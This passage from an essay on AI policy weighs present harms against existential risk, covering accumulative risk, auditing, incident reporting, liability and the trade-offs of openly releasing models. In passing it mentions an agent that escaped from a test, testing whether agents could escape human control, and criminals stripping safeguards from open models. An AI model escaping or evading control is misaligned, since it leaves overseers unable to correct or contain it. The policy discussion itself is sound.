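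Whether companies gain from warnings of danger probably depends on what they are asked to do about it. Saying that a model is almost frighteningly capable may attract customers at no cost. A licensing system could help large firms by keeping out small competitors, whereas a pause would cost them money, and no leading laboratory agreed to the pause proposed in 2023. That record fits the critics' suspicion fairly well, but the suspicion doesn't explain why academics with nothing to sell signed the same statements.

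*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* accuses the executives who signed the extinction statement of insincerity. It argues that if they really believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres and handed everything to governments. An executive could reply that rivals would carry on with less care. That may be sincere, but a company that wanted to keep going would say the same thing, so outsiders can't learn much from it.

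Doubts about a company's motive for warning people are a good reason to want independent tests of dangerous abilities, but not to ignore the results.

### Proposals that reject the choice

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh disputes the assumption that present harms and existential risk are separate. She distinguishes "decisive" risk, the familiar scenario in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe, from "accumulative" risk, which comes from smaller harms that build up and interact. In her account, AI-driven manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and rights violations gradually weaken the institutions that normally help a society recover, until it collapses under a shock it could once have absorbed.

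A hypothetical example shows why the interaction matters. A country has five essential institutions, such as its courts, press and power grid, and can cope unless three or more are in crisis at once. If each is in crisis 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, three or more are in crisis together about 0.9 per cent of the time. If AI doubles each institution's chance of crisis to 20 per cent, that figure rises to 5.8 per cent, nearly seven times as high. The increase could be larger still if one crisis makes the next more likely, as a power cut might disrupt the courts.

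Nobody knows whether real societies behave as the theory describes. They have survived many simultaneous troubles before, and collapse in one country is far short of a permanent loss for humanity. The theory gives no probability, so it is no easier to include in the calculation of expected lives than a machine takeover is. It also fits some present harms better than others. Mass disinformation could plausibly weaken a political system, but one man's wrongful arrest probably won't, and it would be wrong even if it had no further consequences. A government that dealt only with harms likely to accumulate would neglect cases like his.

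Still, Kasirzadeh's account removes one reason for treating the two concerns as rivals. It also resembles the slower failure that Paul Christiano described.

In 2020 Carina Prunkl, also a co-author of Swoboda's, and Jess Whittlestone criticised the labels "near-term" and "long-term" for conflating several distinctions. A problem may arise from present or future systems, its effects may come soon or last for generations, and it may vary in how certain and how extreme it is. These features don't always coincide. Today's models could help someone make a pathogen, which would be extreme and uncertain but not distant, while climate damage from data centres is undramatic and will last a long time. Someone who says that "near-term" problems should come first has not said which of these features matters, or why.

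Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had argued a year earlier that present decisions limit later ones. Price quotes their point that technology can show "strong path dependence". If a city lets its police buy a system that nobody outside the company may inspect, officials miss the chance to learn how inspection works, and the company gains a reason to oppose inspection. Both effects would make it harder to inspect more dangerous systems later. Brauner and Chan's *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in Time in August 2023, similarly argued that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction.

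A measure against one kind of harm may do little about another. For example, a law that requires hiring software to treat men and women alike would do little to contain an agent that breaks into other companies' servers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini make the more modest proposal of judging each project on its merits, whatever its label, and including researchers on both social and catastrophic harms in the same political discussions. This would stop people from dismissing a project because of the camp it came from, although officials would still have to compare the projects' merits.

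### Auditing, incident reports and liability

Several practical measures would help with both kinds of harm. Kapoor and Narayanan say that they and people who consider AI far more dangerous agree on transparency, auditing and legal protection for outside safety researchers, but that as of May 2026 the federal government had taken no concrete action on any of these. Since both sides support the measures, their dispute is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Kapoor and Narayanan blame the government's accumulated procedures and vetoes, which make it hard to do anything that requires agencies to cooperate.

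An auditor with access to a company's model could test it for both racial bias and dangerous biological knowledge. The same legal power to enter, inspect and demand documents would serve both purposes. But the tests would need different expertise, since testing for bias requires knowledge of the people a system affects, and testing for biological risk requires biologists.

Incident reports could also help both sides of the dispute. A shared record might include a wrongful arrest, a chatbot that encouraged a suicide and an agent that escaped from a test, and investigators could look for common causes, such as staff who trusted a system without checking it. The EU AI Act already requires companies to report some serious incidents, and lets European regulators share what they learn with their American counterparts. But the Institute for Law & AI found that this reporting duty has important limitations,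 and wants regulators to interpret it according to its purpose so that cases like the Hugging Face break-in don't go unreported. Reports of near misses are the most useful for preventing catastrophes, but they are also the easiest for a company to leave out because there are no victims to complain.

Liability, the duty to pay for damage one causes, suits moderate harms best. If a company has to compensate everyone whom its software wrongly accuses, it has reason to improve the software. The incentive weakens when the possible damage exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $10 billion. After human extinction, no court would exist to award damages. Regulators could strengthen the incentive by requiring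 insurance or penalising companies for taking the risk, but they would have to do so before the damage occurred.

### Where the trade-offs remain

Some measures address both present harms and existential risk, but people still have to choose between others. Swoboda and colleagues, who think the distraction argument largely fails, accept that some trade-offs exist and give training data as an example. Someone worried about present harms may want a company to focus on removing biased and abusive material, while some accounts of existential risk imply that this would do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

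Staff time is also limited. A regulator with 20 people who can test advanced models would have to divide their time between checking software used in hiring and checking whether AI agents could escape human control. Lawmakers could double the team, but the regulator would still have to choose how much time to give each problem.

Sometimes a measure against one harm makes another worse. If companies publish their models for anyone to download, outside researchers can examine them for bias and small firms can compete with large ones. But criminals can also remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Keeping models closed would make such misuse harder, but it would also hinder outside research and competition, giving a few companies more of the power that Hanna, Bender and Gebru object to. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that governments would then need ever greater control over what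 researchers may publish, because each new model would again raise the question of whether to allow its release. They ask supporters of such restrictions to say in advance where they would stop, including whether they would require approval for every release or limit researchers' movement between countries.
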